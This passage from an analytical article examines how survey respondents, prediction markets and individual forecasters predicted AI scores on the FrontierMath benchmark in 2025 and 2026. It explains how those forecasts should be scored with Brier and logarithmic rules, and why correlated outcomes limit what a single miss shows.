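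The survey's overall median of 40 percent was accurate because it combined a group whose median was far too low with a larger group whose median was too high. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best reported score from 2 to 24 percent. According to Epoch AI, the median was about 30 percent too low before the announcement and about 10 percent too high after it. These errors must be in percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's 24 percent had already passed the earlier median. The two medians were therefore roughly 11 and 51 percent.

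Much of the second group's error came from starting at 24 percent, which was OpenAI's own measurement. AI Digest settled the question on Epoch AI's numbers, and the highest score Epoch AI has measured for o3 is 18.7 percent. Going from 24 to 51 percent raises the logit by 1.19, and the same logit increase from 18.7 percent leads to 43 percent, close to the result. Changing the starting point in the same way lowers the Metaculus median only from 65.7 to 58 percent, so those 15 forecasters also expected faster progress than occurred.

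Epoch AI's analyst had made the same kind of mistake. In May 2025 the analyst expected a score clearly above 50 percent, and thought even 75 percent was reasonable because only about a quarter of the problems were at research level. The analyst later blamed an overreaction to o3 and too much trust in the difficulty tiers, since AI models can guess some answers from an informal argument.

By October, forecasts were too low instead of too high. Manifold's traders put a 57 percent chance on a final record below 35, and only 9 percent on the range that contained the result. The forecasts for 2025 that were too high mostly date from the months after o3.

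### The forecasts for 2026

No comparable survey median is available for 2026. AI Digest repeated its survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited entries until 25 January. Manifold copied the survey's Tier 4 question, so its prices are the nearest substitute.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the first survey, published her forecasts in Planned Obsolescence in January. She expected the best score on Tiers 1 to 3 to be about 80 percent by the end of 2026. The table also includes Manifold's question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* (2024).

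| Forecast made | Source | Forecasters | Event | Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2026 | Planned Obsolescence | 1 | Best score, Tiers 1-3 | About 80% | 89% on v2 in July |
| Feb 2026 | Manifold | 24 | Tier 4 at 90% or more | 4% | 97.6% on v2 in September |
| Mar 2026 | Manifold | 58 | Tiers 1-3 over 80% | 47% | Passed on v2 |
| Apr 2026 | Manifold | 112 | Original benchmark over 85% | 35% | Passed on v2 |
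| May 2026 | Manifold | 33 | Tier 4 at 90% or more | 4% | 97.6% on v2 in September |
| May 2026 | Polymarket | 189 | 90% on "FrontierMath" | 23% | Passed on Tier 4 v2 |
| June 2026 | Manifold | 248 | Tier 4 at 80% or more | 98.9% | Passed on v2 |

A score that passes the threshold settles a question only once the question's judge accepts it. Manifold's Tier 4 question runs until 31 December, and Lifland still has to decide whether v2 is of comparable difficulty. The creator of the June question plans to resolve everything around 1 January 2027. Metaculus has annulled its Tier 4 question for 2026.

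Struct still listed the Polymarket question as active in June, and it is unclear whether the question has paid out since Astra's release. The question's rules don't specify a tier. They rely mainly on information from Epoch AI but also allow "a consensus of credible reporting", which could cover a score that OpenAI measured itself.

Astra will probably meet the spending limit in Manifold's rules. The judge estimates what people would charge to solve the same share of problems, starting with the cheapest, then adds the highest of those charges for each problem the AI system missed. If every problem took a specialist one day at 500 dollars, the allowance for all 41 would be 20,500 dollars. Epoch AI's usual token limit would cap Astra's spending at about 2,000 dollars. OpenAI gave no limit for its own run, but on these numbers that run would have had to cost about ten times Epoch AI's maximum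 to break the rule.

### Scoring a forecast of 4 percent

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is

(q − x)²

where q is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. The logarithmic score is −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Lower is better here too, but there is no worst score.

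A 4 percent forecast for an event that happened has a Brier score of (0.04 − 1)² = 0.922 and a logarithmic score of −ln(0.04) = 3.22.

| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 | 0.000 | 0.01 |
| 4% | 0.922 | 3.22 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 23% | 0.593 | 1.47 | 0.053 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.250 | 0.69 |

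Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), which is zero only at q = p, so any other report has a worse expected score.

The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most for forecasts near 0 and 100 percent. If an event happens, a forecast of 1 percent scores only 0.06 worse than a forecast of 4 percent under the Brier rule, but 1.39 worse under the logarithmic rule. A forecaster who said zero would get an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no later success could offset.

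For a question with several ranges, the Brier score adds the squared errors for all of them. If Lifland accepts Astra's score, Manifold's spread of 9 May will score 1.13. That would be worse than the 0.875 scored by someone who knew nothing about AI and gave each of the eight ranges 12.5 percent. If he rejects v2 and the v1 record of 48 percent stands, the 4 percent on the top range will have a Brier score of 0.002, which will look excellent.

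### What one miss can show

If a forecaster correctly gives each of 25 independent events a 4 percent chance, there is still a 64 percent chance that at least one of them happens. People are also more likely to re-examine a forecast that failed, and anyone who searches enough old forecasts will find a few bad misses by good forecasters.

A miss is still some evidence against a forecast. If a rival forecast had given the event a 36 percent chance instead of 4 percent, someone who had trusted both equally should now think there is a 90 percent chance that the rival was the better of the two, because it made the event nine times as likely. The gap between their logarithmic scores would be 2.20, the natural logarithm of nine. But this comparison doesn't show whether 4 percent was reasonable. That depends on what traders could have known on 9 May, a few days before Epoch AI's notice about the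 faulty problems.

A long record would be a better test. If a forecaster gave 4 percent to each of 100 independent events and nine or more happened, the result would be hard to attribute to luck, because accurate forecasts would produce it only about 2 percent of the time. Questions about FrontierMath cannot provide such a record, because they share a benchmark, a set of models and often the same traders. In 2025 no model scored much above 40 percent, so the forecasts against 80 and 85 percent both came out right. In June 2026 one update changed the prospects of every open question about the benchmark.

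A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n outcomes each have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 1.2. Asking more people the same question does not help either. In the 2025 survey, 132 people gave a valid range that they thought 80 percent likely to contain the best FrontierMath score, and 76.5 percent of the ranges did. That looks like good calibration, but all 132 ranges faced the same outcome. If the record had ended at 60 percent, many of them would have failed together.

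### Why the forecasts for 2026 were too low

Manifold's traders could have misjudged the test, AI progress, or which scores the question would count. A rough calculation separates the first two. Correcting the faulty problems raised the AI co-mathematician's score from 48 percent on v1 to 76 percent on v2, an increase of 1.2 in the logit. If the traders were right about progress and wrong only about the faulty problems, every score they expected should rise by the same 1.2 in the logit. A score of 90 percent on v2 then corresponds to 73 percent on v1, and the traders had given a score at least that high a probability of about 36 percent.

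So if the traders had judged the error rate correctly, their forecast would have been 36 percent instead of 4, even if they expected models to improve at the same pace. That would have removed about two-thirds of the logarithmic penalty. The estimate depends a lot on the system used for the conversion, though. It is 18 percent with GPT-5.4 Pro, which gained less from the correction, and 66 percent with GPT-5.5 Pro, which gained more.

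The question's wording explains little of the 4 percent. It explicitly allowed an updated version of Tier 4. If traders had expected v1 to count and had known its true error rate, they would also have given almost no chance to scores above 65 percent, the most a perfect solver could have reached on v1. They gave a 43 percent chance to scores of 70 or more, which was too optimistic for v1.

Wording matters much more for the questions about the original benchmark. In June, after v2 came out, Manifold's traders gave a 99 percent chance to a score of at least 80 percent on Tiers 1 to 3. That question counts the top score on the leaderboard. The older question about 80 percent counts only scores on the original benchmark, so it might still resolve No for the same performance.

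Cotra's forecast had a similar problem with the test. She predicted that the best model would reach 169 on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities by the end of 2026, and converted that to about 85 percent on Tiers 1 to 3. She lowered this to 80 because progress tends to slow near the top. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89 percent with an index of only 162. She had based the conversion on results from the uncorrected test, where faulty problems held scores down.

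Her forecast of the index itself has held up well. The leader was at 154 when she wrote, and Astra reached 166 in September, slightly ahead of the pace for a steady climb to 169. This suggests she was roughly right about general progress, although the index covers many fields, so a faster rise in mathematics might not show up in it.

### Whether forecasters underestimate AI on other tests

Faulty problems don't fully explain the forecasting errors, because forecasters often did no better on tests without them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a survey conducted from 20 November to 20 December 2025. AI experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert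 expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader commented on the article that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, or 20 percent. GPT-5.2 solved five, those three and two more. The 95 percent Wilson interval for five out of 15 runs from 15 to 58 percent, so the forecast of 14 percent was closer to the model's true ability than it looks from the headline figures. It was still a poor forecast of the record, which can be set by one good result on any of the changing problem sets.

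The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier work shows the same bias. Experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test. The institute also reported on X that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance, and domain experts an 8.6 percent chance, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Their logarithmic scores on that event are 3.77 and 2.45. Olympiad organisers check their problems carefully, so unnoticed errors in the problems cannot explain this miss.

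Cotra also underestimated progress in mathematics in 2026. For 2025 she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath, which she forecast a week before o3. In August 2026, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that AI was reaching the milestones in her newer forecasts 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected, with mathematics clearly ahead. She had given an 80 percent chance to an AI system solving the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad, and several systems got perfect scores there in July. But she had given only about a 20 percent chance to AI writing a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal, and she thought this had come true "in spirit", though some people told her that AI still explained its results too badly to write such a paper alone.

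The median forecast in the 2025 survey was below the actual result on four of the five benchmarks, even though half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The gap was largest on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where the median forecast was 62 percent and the best system scored 82 percent. The half who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.
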